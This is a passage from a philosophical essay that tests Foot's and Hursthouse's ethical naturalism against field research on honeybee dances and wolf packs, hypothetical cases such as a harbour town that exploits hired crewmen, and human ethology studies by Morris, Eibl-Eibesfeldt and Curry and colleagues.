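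Three weeks later, their angles were about as accurate as those of normal bees, but they still exaggerated the distance. Dong and colleagues conclude that dancing correctly requires social learning, and that how bees code distance, though largely genetic, may be partly cultural. They note that the angles could have improved through age, practice in flying and dancing, or following other dancers. The experimental bees also grew up without any older workers, so they may have missed other things besides the chance to learn dancing from them.

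The result shows that removing outside influences can give a false picture of a species. Growing up among experienced dancers is part of how honeybees live. A naturalist who knew only colonies raised without them would have recorded the wrong code for distance, and might then have judged a normal bee defective. Dong and colleagues avoided this mistake because they had ordinary colonies for comparison, but the first people to study the social life of wolves closely often made a similar one.

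### The alpha wolf

Schenkel's *Expression Studies on Wolves* (1947) described the social behaviour of captive wolves at the zoo in Basel. This and later studies of other captive groups led to the famous picture of a pack whose members constantly competed for rank, with an "alpha" male and female at the top keeping the rest in check. Researchers looked for signs of a future alpha among captive pups.

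The wolf biologist David Mech acknowledges in *Wolf news and information* that his own 1970 book on wolves, which stayed in print until 2022, is partly responsible for this idea's popularity. But in *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs* (1999), he argued that the idea was based on unrepresentative wolves. Zoos had usually put together unrelated animals from different places and kept them together for years. Mech compared studying these groups to studying human family life in refugee camps.

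A typical wild pack is a family of a breeding pair and their offspring from the last one to three years. Most of the young leave at one or two years old to look for a mate and start their own packs. Most wolves therefore get to breed by leaving home, not by defeating their parents in the contest that was supposed to decide who breeds.

Mech's own evidence came from 13 summers on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, where people had rarely hunted wolves. He got one pack so used to him that he could watch from as little as a metre away. He and an assistant recorded each time one wolf lowered itself before another or licked up at the other's mouth.

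In the summers of 1990 and 1991 they counted 80 acts of submission. The mother submitted to the father 35 times, and an old female that no longer bred submitted to the two of them 43 times. Only two acts went the other way, one of them when the father approached the mother and her young pups in the den. So the wolves had a rank order, but it followed age and parenthood, and Mech saw no contests over it in all 13 summers. He also could not tell the most common form of submission apart from begging for food.

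This was one pack, and Mech watched it only in summer. He accepted that tension might rise in the breeding season, although he doubted this for packs with a single breeding pair. He also thought "alpha" might still suit the few large packs in which several females have litters. However, several field studies besides the one on Ellesmere had also supported his main claim, that the pack is a family.

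Schenkel may have described his captive wolves accurately. Mech thought that labels like "alpha" were probably right for captive groups, since most species would form a hierarchy if people put strangers together in an enclosure. The mistake was to conclude from these captive wolves that wolves in general compete for rank, which would have distorted judgements about individuals. A two-year-old that deferred to the older wolves and then left would look like a failure by the standard of the captive packs, although this is normal behaviour for a young wolf in a wild family.

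It is mostly true that more observation corrected the error, but another 50 years of watching captive wolves would only have confirmed the hierarchy. The right answer was already available at the time. The biologist Adolph Murie had reported in 1944 that wild packs were families, and Schenkel mentioned the possibility in a footnote. To correct the error, someone had to suspect that the enclosure was producing the behaviour, then observe wolves in the wild.

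Researchers corrected their mistakes about bees in the same way. Beutler's empty feeder exposed a confusion between food and distance, Wenner's doubts led others to design better tests, and the radar team found a way to work without scented bait. In each case, outsiders to the species proposed what a behaviour was for, or what in the setting was causing it, and other outsiders checked.

### The wolf that does not hunt and the bee that does not dance

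In *Natural Goodness*, Foot described a honeybee that finds nectar but does not dance, and a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt. She held that both are defective because of how they behave towards the rest of their group.

The field research supports Foot's examples but makes them harder to apply. Many normal wolves eat without hunting. Pups do, and so does a mother with young pups, because the breeding male brings her food while she looks after them. Mech describes a division of labour in which females do more of the care and defence of pups and males do more of the foraging. An observer therefore cannot identify a free rider just by noting which wolves ate and which stayed behind. Foot's verdict on free riders fits a wolf that can hunt, has no other task and still leaves the hunting to the others.

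Her example of the silent bee needs similar care, because a bee with nothing wrong with it may stay silent when the food source is poor or when the bees around it cannot use the information. Von Frisch found that foragers slow their dancing and eventually stop when syrup becomes weak or scarce, even if they go on collecting it. In *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed bees from the part of the comb where dances take place, and returning foragers danced less often. Foragers also danced less often when the researchers kept the number of bees the same but replaced some adults with bees less than three days old, which do not follow dances.

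Even when the food is good and other bees are ready to follow the dance, researchers disagree about how much it helps the colony. Christoph Grüter and colleagues disoriented the dancers in some colonies for 18 days by keeping out the light and laying the combs flat. These colonies produced 29 per cent more honey than colonies with working dances, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Honeybees' waggle dance no longer useful in some cultivated landscapes* (2019). The researchers had expected them to do worse. They suspected that bees save time by ignoring confused dances and searching for themselves, which may help where flowers are thinly scattered.

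Other results suggest that the dance does help colonies. In *Combined effects of waggle dance communication and landscape heterogeneity*, disrupting the dances cut the pollen that colonies collected by 40 per cent but did not reduce their nectar. Schürch and Grüter (2014), in *Dancing Bees Improve Colony Foraging Success as Long-Term Benefits Outweigh Short-Term Costs*, had found in simulations that location information helped in almost all conditions. They also noted that many experiments switched the same colony back and forth between working and disrupted dances. Recruits may return to a good source for days, so the benefits of working dances would carry over into the disrupted phase.

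These experiments scrambled the dances without stopping them, so none of the colonies consisted of non-dancing bees like Foot's. They still raise a problem for her example. If dancing helps colonies in some landscapes and not in others, how we judge a bee that does not dance depends on which landscape belongs to its natural history. Grüter's team suggested that humans may have created environments to which the dance is poorly suited. A follower of Foot could then say that dancing is part of the honeybee's way of life and that modern farmland is a bad place for that way of life. That reply is reasonable, but it requires a view about which settings count as the bee's own.

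### When selection favours the free rider

Chrisoula Andreou and Millum raise a deeper objection to Foot from evolutionary biology. They question whether cooperation is the only natural way for members of a cooperative species to live, because selection can maintain a minority that lives at the expense of the majority.

In an invented example, let *p* be the share of free riders among a region's wolves, and suppose that a free rider's reproductive success is 10 − 20*p* and a hunter's is 8 − 10*p*. Both do worse as free riders spread, because fewer wolves hunt, but free riders lose more because they also compete with each other for scraps. At *p* = 0.1, a free rider scores 8 and a hunter 7, so free riding spreads. At *p* = 0.3, the scores are 4 and 5, so it declines. The population settles at *p* = 0.2, where both score 6.

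A naturalist would find these free riders in every generation, breeding as successfully as the hunters. Something similar happens in bluegill sunfish, where large males guard nests while some smaller males slip in and fertilise eggs there. The small males are not obviously defective sunfish.

Foot has a partial answer, since free-riding wolves would starve without hunters, who could live without them. This is a reason to include hunting in the account of how wolves live and to treat free riding as a way of exploiting it. But a hive made up only of drones would starve too, and drones are not defective workers. They presumably differ from free-riding wolves because the colony needs them for mating. So to reach Foot's verdict, an observer has to ask what each type contributes to the others as well as how well it does for itself. An evolutionary biologist may reply that this distinction is irrelevant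 to selection.

Harmful behaviour strengthens the objection. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs of the males they have driven out. The mothers are then ready to mate sooner, and the newcomers leave more offspring. Bull elephant seals sometimes crush pups while fighting over females. The philosopher William FitzPatrick has argued from such cases that the traits of organisms ultimately serve to spread genes, not to make the animals flourish. If he is right, it is a mistake to base a standard of a good life on the functions of traits, even for non-human animals.

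Lott replies that Millum confuses the evolutionary idea of function, borrowed from Millikan, with the part a trait plays in the characteristic life of its kind. Natural-historical judgements describe that part, and Lott thinks evolutionary theory can neither undermine nor replace them.

This reply protects Foot from having to say that whatever spreads genes is good, but it is less clear that it changes the verdict on the lion. Killing cubs is no accident in a male lion's life. It may be how he comes to have cubs of his own, and it seems to play a part in the life cycle, as Foot's test requires. Her followers could accept this and say that a male who spares the cubs is lacking as a lion. That would imply nothing about humans, who have a different life form. Her followers could instead deny that killing cubs is part of a lion's flourishing, but then they would need an account of flourishing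 that goes beyond what lions regularly do to survive and reproduce.

Both sides can accept the same field notes about what male lions do and how many cubs they father. They disagree about what makes a trait part of a sound life. That disagreement doesn't arise because they lack a lion's point of view, and watching more lions would not settle it.

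## Hursthouse's four ends and what they yield when applied to humans

The disagreement about the lion was about what a trait must contribute to before it counts as part of a sound life. In chapter 9 of *On Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse gives a definite answer with a list of four ends, which she builds up step by step from plants to humans.

### From the cactus to the wolf

Hursthouse begins with plants. A botanist assesses a cactus by asking whether its parts (such as roots and spines) and its reactions (such as how it takes up water) help it survive and help its species continue.

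Animals also do more than absorb nutrients. A hawk, for example, must see a mouse, dive and seize it. Roy (2017), who closely reconstructs the chapter in *Virtue Ethics for Relational Beings*, reports that Hursthouse places the change at "some indeterminate point", since sponges and barnacles may be no harder to assess than plants. Beyond that point, a naturalist must also consider actions, emotions and desires. An animal with excellent teeth but no desire to eat is defective, as is one that does not fear its predators.

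For animals that can feel, Hursthouse adds another end, which is characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain. She judges these by what is characteristic of the species, not by adding up pleasures and subtracting pains as a utilitarian might. A dog that cannot feel pain is not a better dog, because pain warns dogs of injury. Nor is an animal defective because giving birth hurts, as long as the pain is about normal for its species.

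For social animals, Hursthouse adds the good functioning of the group. She defines a group as functioning well when it helps its members survive, contribute to the next generation and enjoy what their kind enjoys. An animal that will not groom others or refuses to play may therefore be defective even if it is perfectly healthy. Hursthouse says she does not know enough physiology to name a body part that serves this end. The honeybee's barbed sting looks like one, since it protects the hive and often kills the bee that uses it.

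| Living thing | Aspects to assess | Ends to assess them by |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Parts and reactions | Individual survival; continuance of the species |
| Animals that feel | The same, with actions, emotions and desires | The same, with characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain |
| Social animals | The same | The same, with the good functioning of the social group |
| Humans | The same, with actions done for reasons | The same four |

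A naturalist has to apply the ends together. Settegast, in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends*, stresses that each end limits what can count as serving the others. A stag that hid in a thicket all year might outlive every other stag, but it would never mate, so its caution would be a defect. Conversely, a sting is a good thing for a bee to have even though using it kills the bee.

Hursthouse adds that these verdicts hold only for the most part and are often imprecise. A sound wolf may starve in a bad winter. Two wolves may each be better than the other in some respect, with no answer to which is better overall. But she regards the verdicts as objective in the way that botany and ethology (the study of animal behaviour) are, so whether a wolf is sound does not depend on what shepherds think of wolves.

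### Where the list comes from

That claim to objectivity covers the verdicts a naturalist reaches once the ends are chosen. In *Morality and Virtue*, Copp and Sobel (2004) ask what gives these ends their authority and point out that different scientific observers would choose different ones. An evolutionary biologist would ask how much an animal is likely to contribute genetically to later generations. A natural historian might compare a parrot with typical parrots in their historical range, even if the parrot lives somewhere typical parrots would do badly. A vet who cared about each animal as a doctor cares about a patient would dislike anything that put the animal at risk.

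Alarm calls show how far these standards can diverge. Suppose a ground squirrel's call raises its own risk of dying by 2 percentage points and lowers the risk for each of ten neighbours by 1 point. The vet sees a dangerous habit. The call is probably a good trait by Hursthouse's list, because the neighbours' combined benefit is 10 points and the caller's added risk is only 2. The evolutionary biologist needs to know how closely the neighbours are related to the caller. Full siblings share half of the caller's genes by descent, so the benefit counts as 10 × ½ = 5, which is more than the added risk. First cousins share an eighth, so the benefit counts as only 1.25, which is less than the added risk, and a squirrel that calls for cousins does badly by the biologist's standard.

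None of these observers is mistaken about squirrels, and they would agree about a broken leg or an infected eye. They disagree about what an animal does for others, which is the part of a natural history that matters most for ethics.

An outsider could easily identify two of the ends on Hursthouse's list, survival and reproduction, from observation alone, since naturalists already rely on them to work out what a badger's claws are for. An observer can also learn a good deal about enjoyment and pain, because animals work for some things and flinch from others. It is harder to discover whether enjoyment is an end in itself. Brown (2005), in *Really Naturalizing Virtue*, accepts the general approach but argues that enjoyment and a well-functioning group are only means to survival and reproductive success. An observer would record the same behavior either way, because in most animals pleasure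 and successful living go together.

Roy argues from the psychological effects of prolonged solitary confinement that humans need recognition from one another, and he proposes adding the granting of recognition to Hursthouse's list of ends. This is encouraging for an outsider, who could observe the harm done to isolated prisoners as well as anyone. But Hursthouse could count the same harm as pain, or as what happens to a social animal without a group, so the evidence that isolation damages people doesn't settle how many ends there are.

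Hursthouse considers two candidates for a further end that only rational animals would have: contemplation, and preparing the soul for an afterlife. She dismisses contemplation, remarking that even philosophers have baulked at following Aristotle on it. She rejects the afterlife because accepting it would take her from naturalism into supernaturalism. A Martian would have no such reason to leave it out. It would find tombs, temples and prayers in most places where humans have lived, and might well write that humans spend part of their lives preparing for another one. To reach Hursthouse's list, the Martian would have to decide that these people were mistaken about what they were preparing for, or that the ends of a species must be ones that a naturalist can accept.

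Copp and Sobel suspect that Foot and Hursthouse chose this way of assessing animals because it resembles the moral assessment of humans. If so, the resemblance may help explain their ethical views, but it cannot support them against a rival who starts with a different list. Though hard to prove, the suspicion fits the squirrel case, where the animal that takes a risk for its neighbours rates better by the list but not by all the sciences.

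### Courage, honesty, charity and celibacy

An outsider who accepts the list anyway can then apply it to humans. Hursthouse leaves evaluation of the body to medicine, since weak kidneys don't make someone an ethically worse human being. The remaining things to evaluate are emotions, desires, and actions done from inclination or for reasons. Upbringing and choice can shape all of these, and a character trait is roughly a settled pattern in them, so Hursthouse uses the four ends to test traits.

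Courage easily passes Hursthouse's test. Wolves take risks to defend themselves, their cubs and one another, and courage leads humans to do the same. Honesty allows people to cooperate and to pass on what they know, so each generation does not have to start again. Charity keeps other members of the group alive and relieves their pain, and charity toward the young helps the species continue.

An outsider could confirm much of this. After a short time among fishing crews, they would see that a boat is safer when its crew report leaks truthfully and go back for a man overboard. The evidence is weaker against a more careful liar. Settegast describes Hursthouse's immoralist, who thinks that lying convincingly takes only some talent and practice because most people are too trusting. If such people are rare, they can enjoy the benefits of general honesty while lying whenever it is safe. The outsider's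 evidence shows that humans need honesty to be common. To show that this liar has a defect, the outsider would need Hursthouse's further claims about human life, for example that liars are usually found out and that there is no real friendship without trust. The outsider could check the first claim by observation, but the second depends on what counts as real friendship.

Hursthouse uses the four ends to evaluate character traits, and evaluates a practice such as celibacy only through the traits that lead people to adopt it. One person may give up family life out of devotion to nursing the sick, and another out of selfishness, because children would be a nuisance. This focus on character explains why, as Foot had said, choosing childlessness need not be a defect, even though a celibate person does nothing directly to continue the species.

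Hursthouse (2002) extends this reasoning in *Virtue Ethics vs. Rule-Consequentialism*, a reply to the philosopher Brad Hooker. She argues that homosexuality is not a vice because it is not a character trait, and so cannot be assessed as a virtue or a vice. Vegetarianism is not a trait either, though compassion may well require it. She and Hooker also agree that there could be a duty to have children in certain circumstances, perhaps if only a few hundred people had survived a catastrophe.

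These results are sensible, but they make fieldwork harder. To find the trait behind someone's childlessness, an observer would have to watch how that person treats patients, relatives and strangers over many years.

The 2002 paper also states a weaker version of the test, in which a virtue must conduce to the four ends "or at least not be inimical to" them. A trait that does nothing for the continuance of the species can still be a virtue if it does no harm. This version protects many harmless ways of living, but it also makes it easier for traits that most people would call vicious to pass.

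### A prosperous town that cheats strangers

A hypothetical harbour town of 3,000 people hires 400 men from poor countries every year to crew its boats in winter. The town promises them good wages, takes away their papers when they arrive, pays them a tenth of what it promised, and sends the injured home with nothing. Winter fishing kills one crewman in a hundred each year, so four of the hired men drown. The townspeople are honest, brave and generous among themselves. They look after their widows and leave their doors unlocked.

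The townspeople have a closed loyalty, meaning that they are devoted to one another and accept any treatment of people outside the town. An outsider with Hursthouse's list would test this trait against each of the four ends as follows.

**Individual survival.** Closed loyalty does well on this end. When the town's own people crewed the boats, four of them drowned each winter. Now the town hires strangers, and four of them drown instead. Hursthouse explains in a note to her reply to Hooker that survival and enjoyment concern the individual who has the trait, so the strangers' deaths don't count against the townspeople's loyalty here.

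**Continuance of the species.** The town's families are large and healthy. Four deaths a year do not affect the survival of a species with more than eight billion members.

**Characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain.** The townspeople have feasts, long marriages and few worries. Some may feel guilty, but children who grow up thinking that strangers don't matter will probably feel little guilt as adults. Hursthouse would object that an enjoyment is characteristic of humans only if reason can rightly endorse it. As with Foot's example of the Wests, an observer who had only the list could not apply that condition.

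**Good functioning of the social group.** The town functions well by Hursthouse's definition because it helps its members to survive, raise children and enjoy themselves. If the strangers also belong to the group, then the group does not function well, because it cheats and endangers nearly an eighth of its 3,400 members.

The result therefore depends on who belongs to the group, which the list does not specify. Membership is usually clear with wolves, because a pack is a family that travels together. Wolves often kill members of other packs that enter their territory, and biologists do not count this as a defect in the killers. An outsider who applied the same practice to humans would draw the group's boundary where the townspeople draw it.

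The list does give grounds for condemning much of what happens in the town. A man who robs his neighbour, abandons a crewmate or neglects his children is defective by several of the ends. The ends would also count against closed loyalty if the strangers could take revenge, if foreign buyers stopped coming, or if people who lied to strangers all winter began lying to each other, and such things do happen. But if these are the only objections, the town could meet them by cheating weaker strangers and hiding it better, which would make its conduct worse.

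Foot offers a better defence. In a passage that Roy discusses, she argues that humans need to be confident that a stranger who finds them asleep will not think it all right to kill them or take their tools. A natural history describes humans in general, so an outsider should ask what would happen if closed loyalty were the human way of life. Nobody could travel or trade safely, and the townspeople would suffer as soon as they left home.

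This argument shows that humans need some restraint between strangers, but not how far that restraint must extend. People could sleep just as soundly if everyone spared those who might one day be able to harm them and did as they liked with the rest. The rest would include the 400 crewmen, who have no papers, money or powerful friends.

### Equal concern and the gangster

The philosopher Christopher Gowans makes the general version of this objection. Foot and Hursthouse both describe virtuous people as if every human being had moral worth and deserved consideration. Gowans argues that the natural ends do not support this assumption and at best justify charity toward a limited number of people.

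Two of the four ends, the continuance of the species and the good functioning of the social group, leave out the stranger who is neither a member of the group nor needed for humanity to survive. A species can continue while a great many of its members live wretchedly, and caring that there will be humans in a thousand years is different from caring about a man who drowned last winter. The good functioning of the group involves concern for particular people, but only for its members.

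Watson (1997), in *On the Primacy of Character*, had raised a similar doubt by asking whether an objective theory could establish that a gangster cannot be a good human being. A theory that any observer could accept may be too loose to exclude the gangster, while one that does exclude him may only restate the ethical views its author already held.

The four ends are more useful for judging a gangster than for judging the harbour town. He lives among the people he robs, depends on their roads and hospitals, and would have nothing to steal if they all lived as he does. Many gangsters also die young. A boss who retired rich is a weak counterexample, since verdicts about traits hold only for the most part, just as one smoker who lives to 95 does not make smoking healthy. So an outsider could reasonably record that gangsters are bad for cities and often for themselves. But this treats the city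 as the gangster's group. If his group is the gang, his loyalty and nerve may be just what it needs, and the four ends alone do not determine which group to use.

Settegast replies to Gowans that Hursthouse never meant the four ends as a test to apply directly to moral beliefs. On this reading, people assess their beliefs from within an ethical outlook, which consists of the beliefs about human life they acquired growing up. The four ends guide that reasoning and help to make sense of it, but do not replace it. Someone with a decent upbringing knows without the list that cheating the crewmen is unjust.

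This is probably a fair account of Hursthouse, who says in the 2002 paper that she rejects foundationalism and does not treat the continuance of the species as a foundational value. It answers Gowans, but if the list works only for someone who already has an ethical outlook, a Martian who has the list and no such outlook cannot use it to judge the town.

The philosopher Jessy Jordan's defence of Foot has a similar drawback. Jordan is responding to Scott Woodcock, who argues that natural norms either yield morally objectionable results or have to be supplemented by an independent standard. Jordan concedes that Foot ends up with a standard that empirically typical norms do not supply, but argues that this does not damage Foot's theory. Even if that is right, an outsider who records what is typical of humans would still lack the standard.

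### Why the human species?

The harbour town raises doubts about the boundary of the group, and Copp and Sobel raise similar doubts about the boundary of the species. They accept for the sake of argument that an individual is always good or bad as a member of some kind, but point out that each individual belongs to many kinds. A townsman is a human, a mammal, a sentient being, a rational agent, a member of a local population and the bearer of a particular genotype. Copp and Sobel see no reason in Hursthouse why "human" should be the kind that determines what is morally good for him.

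Settegast reports John Lemos's replies to two of these alternatives. A larger class such as "mammal" provides no rival standard, because a lion can be a good mammal only by being a good lion, just as a chair can be good furniture only by being a good chair. Local groups don't provide one either. Humans form communities because communities serve a purpose in human life, so a community's standards derive from those of the species.

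The point about mammals is convincing. The point about communities means that the harbour town's customs are not the final standard for its people. But this is not enough to help the crewmen, because closed loyalty also did well when the outsider tested it by the ends of the species.

Hursthouse thinks that the idea of a person, understood simply as a self-conscious being, has too little content to yield the standards people use in judging one another. Nothing about how to raise children or treat the old follows from self-consciousness alone. She also describes becoming a person as part of growing up as a human, so that human standards apply to it. She thinks that the idea of a genotype, with gene replication as its measure of success, also has too little content to yield the standards people use.

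We can learn little about childcare from the idea of a "person", but someone who thinks morality protects all persons equally may want an idea that thin because it leaves nobody out. The crewmen count as persons too, since they are as self-conscious as the people who cheat them.

The choice of species has consequences outside it too. Peter Singer recommends a benevolence that takes no account of species boundaries, and Hursthouse suggests, with some hesitation, that this could not be a virtue because it seems unlikely to serve the continuance of the human species and the good functioning of the group. Copp and Sobel draw out what they think follows. If we met creatures as rational and as pleasant as ourselves, and exploiting them would make human life go better, we would be defective if we did not exploit them fully. (A Martian who came to study human ethics would have reason to read this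 part carefully.)

In her reply to Hooker, however, Hursthouse says that courage may require someone to sacrifice their life for an animal or an alien. This is again because the test applies to traits. Courage and compassion serve the four ends in general, and people who have them will sometimes use them for the sake of other species. This shows that the list permits a compassion that extends to Martians, but not that a compassion limited to humans would be any worse. By the four ends, the limited kind might do slightly better.

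Whether Singer's benevolence would damage human life is partly a factual question. Copp and Sobel give the example of a snail whose shell is much stronger than other snails' shells and no heavier. The shell is unusual for the species, but it is an excellent one. Unusually wide benevolence might be similar if it did little harm to other humans. Giving up meat, for instance, does not obviously threaten the species or break up communities, and an outsider could help to settle this by observing people who live that way. Still, the four ends give no clear ground for condemning a town that cheats strangers, which is awkward because they gave Hursthouse some ground for doubting a benevolence that would have protected those strangers.

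### What the list leaves blank

John Hare thinks Hursthouse's account has problems even when applied to plants and animals. He grants that an oak's roots are good when they feed the tree, but denies that this settles what a good oak is. Oaks compete for light and soil, and a wood contains as many weak specimens as strong ones. According to Moral Apologetics, Hare finds that Hursthouse's concessions about imprecise verdicts leave the goodness of an oak frustratingly indeterminate. He also doubts that her account can settle how common cooperation ought to be among wolves, since its usefulness depends on circumstances.

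A botanist can live with this, since little depends on which of two healthy oaks is the better oak. In ethics, the open questions are often the ones people most need to answer. Hare attributes this to human nature, which he says prompts us to both good and bad, and he looks to divine command to sort the promptings. One can accept his explanation without accepting his appeal to divine command. Townspeople who care for their widows and townspeople who cheat the crewmen may be acting on the same attachment to their own people, and the four ends do not distinguish between the two.

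There is also a gap at the level of everyday conduct. In *Relativism and Action-Guidance in Hursthouse's Virtue Ethics*, Duclos argues that a virtue can guide people's actions only when a culture has given it specific content. His example, taken from Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope*, is courage among the Crow, a Native American people. A Crow warrior could show courage by planting a ceremonial stick at the edge of Crow territory and defending it to the death, by stealing an enemy's horse, or by taking a weapon from a living enemy. When the American government destroyed that way of life in the late nineteenth century, those acts stopped making sense, and telling someone to be courageous no longer gave them any guidance about what to do.

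An outsider who had only the list would know that the Crow needed courage, as all humans do, but not that planting a stick was an act of courage. Fieldwork could fill that gap. Lear learned what the stick meant without being a Crow, and a patient Martian might do the same. It is much less clear that the Martian could learn from fieldwork whether a man who took a stranger's horse had shown courage, committed theft, or done both.

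## Attempts to study humans as zoologists study other species

From the 1960s, several researchers trained in studying animals applied the same fieldwork methods to humans, and others later searched anthropologists' reports for moral rules that hold everywhere. Such work could produce a record of what people do and approve of, but the argument from natural history also needs a standard for judging whether people live well or badly.

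### Morris's ape and Midgley's wolf

Desmond Morris had studied under the ethologist Niko Tinbergen and been in charge of the mammals at London Zoo. He began *The Naked Ape* (1967) like a museum zoologist, noting that humans are the only hairless one of the 193 living species of monkeys and apes. He then described how humans feed, mate, fight and rear their young. The book was a bestseller, but the textbook chapter *Evolutionary Psychology* calls it full of speculation about how human behaviour evolved. For example, Morris suggested that couples became faithful because the men had to leave the women behind when they went hunting, which nobody could check by watching couples today.

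Morris set aside small, remote societies as untypical and relied on successful people in large modern cultures. But humans lived in small bands for most of their history, so success in the modern world is a doubtful guide to what is typical of humans. Wolf researchers made a similar mistake when they relied on zoo packs.

He did judge some individuals, writing that monks, nuns and lifelong bachelors are aberrant from the standpoint of reproduction. This is true, but reproduction is only one end, and Foot and Hursthouse hold that failing to serve it is not enough to make a monk defective.

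The philosopher Mary Midgley, who studied at Oxford alongside Foot and Anscombe, took more from ethology than they did. "We are not just rather like animals; we are animals," she wrote at the start of *Beast and Man* (1978). *Mary Midgley's meta-ethics and Neo-Aristotelian naturalism* (Robson, 2024) argues that the book belongs in the same tradition as Foot's work. Midgley valued ethologists' patient observation, which had shown that many animals are more orderly and affectionate than folklore suggests. People had always pictured the wolf as the shepherd sees it when it seizes a lamb. Midgley compared this to judging the shepherd by how he looks to a lamb he has decided to turn into mutton.

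She also accepted that each species has a nature, a characteristic pattern of inherited powers and tendencies, and that this pattern sets a standard. By that standard, a wolf that seriously neglects its cubs is acting out of character, and something is wrong with it.

She rejected the habit in popular ethology of explaining human life by one powerful motive, such as aggression, and treating everything else as that motive in disguise. She thought that human nature contains many needs and wants, which often conflict, and that none of them underlies the rest. She also did not think that whatever is natural is good, and later wrote of virtues and vices that "our nature provides for both."

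But if spite and kindness are both natural, we cannot learn from a list of natural tendencies which to encourage. Midgley imagined an extraterrestrial who had studied every war, massacre and genocide in history and might conclude that it is natural for humans to slaughter one another. This visitor would make the shepherd's mistake, and could partly correct it by studying nurseries and hospitals too. The fuller record would still include the massacres, and the visitor would need some way to rank what it had seen.

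Midgley answered that a good life balances the conflicting parts of our nature. Robson acknowledges that a critic can still ask how we know that a balanced nature is good and a fragmented one bad. Midgley drew on Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, and held that "our own sense of how our nature works" governs the balance. So she offers a standard for humans, but it relies on a sense that the extraterrestrial would not have.

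### A camera pointed at the forest

Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, an Austrian student of Konrad Lorenz, had studied animals for about 20 years before he founded human ethology, the biological study of human behaviour. In the early 1960s he and the diver and biologist Hans Hass looked for films of everyday social life. Eibl-Eibesfeldt told LaFreniere (2018), in *Everything Goes, but Nothing Works*, that the archives had plenty of films of hut-building, weaving and pottery, but none showing how mothers in different cultures hug their children or how people greet each other.

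People tend to behave differently when they notice a camera, so the two men used a lens with a mirror that turned the view by 90 degrees. The camera pointed at the trees while it filmed a family outside a nearby house. Schiefenhoevel (2018), in *Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, Founder of Human Ethology and the Human Ethology Film Archive*, recalls that this worked only for a while, because most people realised that nobody would spend hours filming a forest where nothing happened.

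Eibl-Eibesfeldt concentrated on five societies:

- the Yanomami of the upper Orinoco in Venezuela
- the San of the Kalahari
- the Himba, who herd cattle in Namibia
- the Eipo of the New Guinea highlands
- the Trobriand Islanders, who garden and fish off Papua New Guinea

He and his colleagues returned to some of the societies for decades and collected about 300 kilometres of film, mostly of unstaged encounters. He watched without joining in, as he would have watched animals, but for each society he recruited a colleague who knew the language and the people well, which no wolf biologist can do.

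Eibl-Eibesfeldt's best-known finding is the eyebrow flash, a quick lift of the eyebrows when people meet on friendly terms. Macmillan's *The eyebrow flash*, a textbook illustration, shows it in film frames of a French woman and a Yanomami man. Schiefenhoevel describes it as a "yes" to social contact. The psychologist Paul Ekman questioned the finding at first, but Eibl-Eibesfeldt said that researchers had come to accept the eyebrow flash as a species-wide display.

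An observer cannot tell what raised eyebrows mean from the movement alone. The Center for Nonverbal Studies lists them as a threat in baboons, mandrills and cebus monkeys, so a Martian who had studied baboons first might conclude that humans who raise their eyebrows at friends are threatening them. It could correct this mistake by noting what usually follows, such as a smile or an embrace. Being human gave Eibl-Eibesfeldt a head start, but an outsider could have reached the same conclusion.

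He also filmed children who had been deaf and blind from birth. They made basic expressions such as smiles, laughs and angry frowns, although they had never seen a face or heard anyone describe one. Honeybees, by contrast, had danced badly at first when they had no experienced dancers to follow.

This is good natural history, but it provides very little basis for judging a person. Eibl-Eibesfeldt reported that adults in Japan tend to suppress the eyebrow flash because they consider it improper. Someone who keeps their forehead still out of courtesy has nothing wrong with them, unlike someone who cannot move it because of paralysis. Such findings help show why Hursthouse thinks ethology offers too little to base ethics on.

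Eibl-Eibesfeldt came closer to ethics with what he called the norm of possession. In his films from many cultures, small children treated "I had it first" as a good argument. A child who had grabbed something generally gave it back, even to a weaker owner, and he said that the "pangs of conscience" showed in the child's expression. The film shows a face and a hesitating hand. A Martian could learn that this expression often comes before the return of a toy, but might take it for fear of a beating. Eibl-Eibesfeldt saw conscience in it partly because he knew what a bad conscience is like.

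The norm also had exceptions. Children of higher rank, or from outside the circle, sometimes took things and kept them, which damaged friendly relations. People in the harbour town that cheated its hired crewmen followed much the same rule, respecting one another's belongings but not those of strangers. Films can show when people stop respecting property, but not whether they are right to do so.

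Eibl-Eibesfeldt sometimes moved from describing human behavior to giving advice. He believed that hostility to foreigners develops from toddlers' fear of strangers, and he argued publicly that a society can absorb only a certain number of newcomers from other cultures. Schiefenhoevel, who admired him, says that nobody has yet corroborated the claim about toddlers. Even if someone did, that would not show how adults should treat immigrants, since toddlers also do things, such as biting, that adults should not.

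### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Approval is hard to film, and Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used anthropologists' written reports instead. They were testing a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to identify seven kinds of behaviour that, if the theory is right, people in every culture should regard as good: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting prior possession.

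Their material came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies from around the world, and covered a sample of 60 societies from six regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable description, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and could use the language. Searches by subject and keyword produced 3,460 paragraphs.

Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and marked whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. Their codes matched on 8,704 of 9,982 decisions, or 87 per cent. Agreement was easy because most behaviours were marked absent, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.58 overall and 0.75 for property, but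 only 0.14 for dividing disputed goods, because the third coder had counted any kind of sharing. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed.

They ended with 962 observations, and the behaviour counted as good in 961 of them. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer wrote that they find stealing openly admirable because it shows that the thief is not afraid. In seven other paragraphs on the Chuuk, respecting property counted as good.

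The coding rules make this near-unanimity less impressive. Coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The codebook defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", and it listed revenge under reciprocity and siding with one's group in a dispute under helping the group. An honest ethnographer could have written a chapter about the harbour town's loyalty, courage and unlocked doors, and each paragraph would have counted as evidence for the theory.

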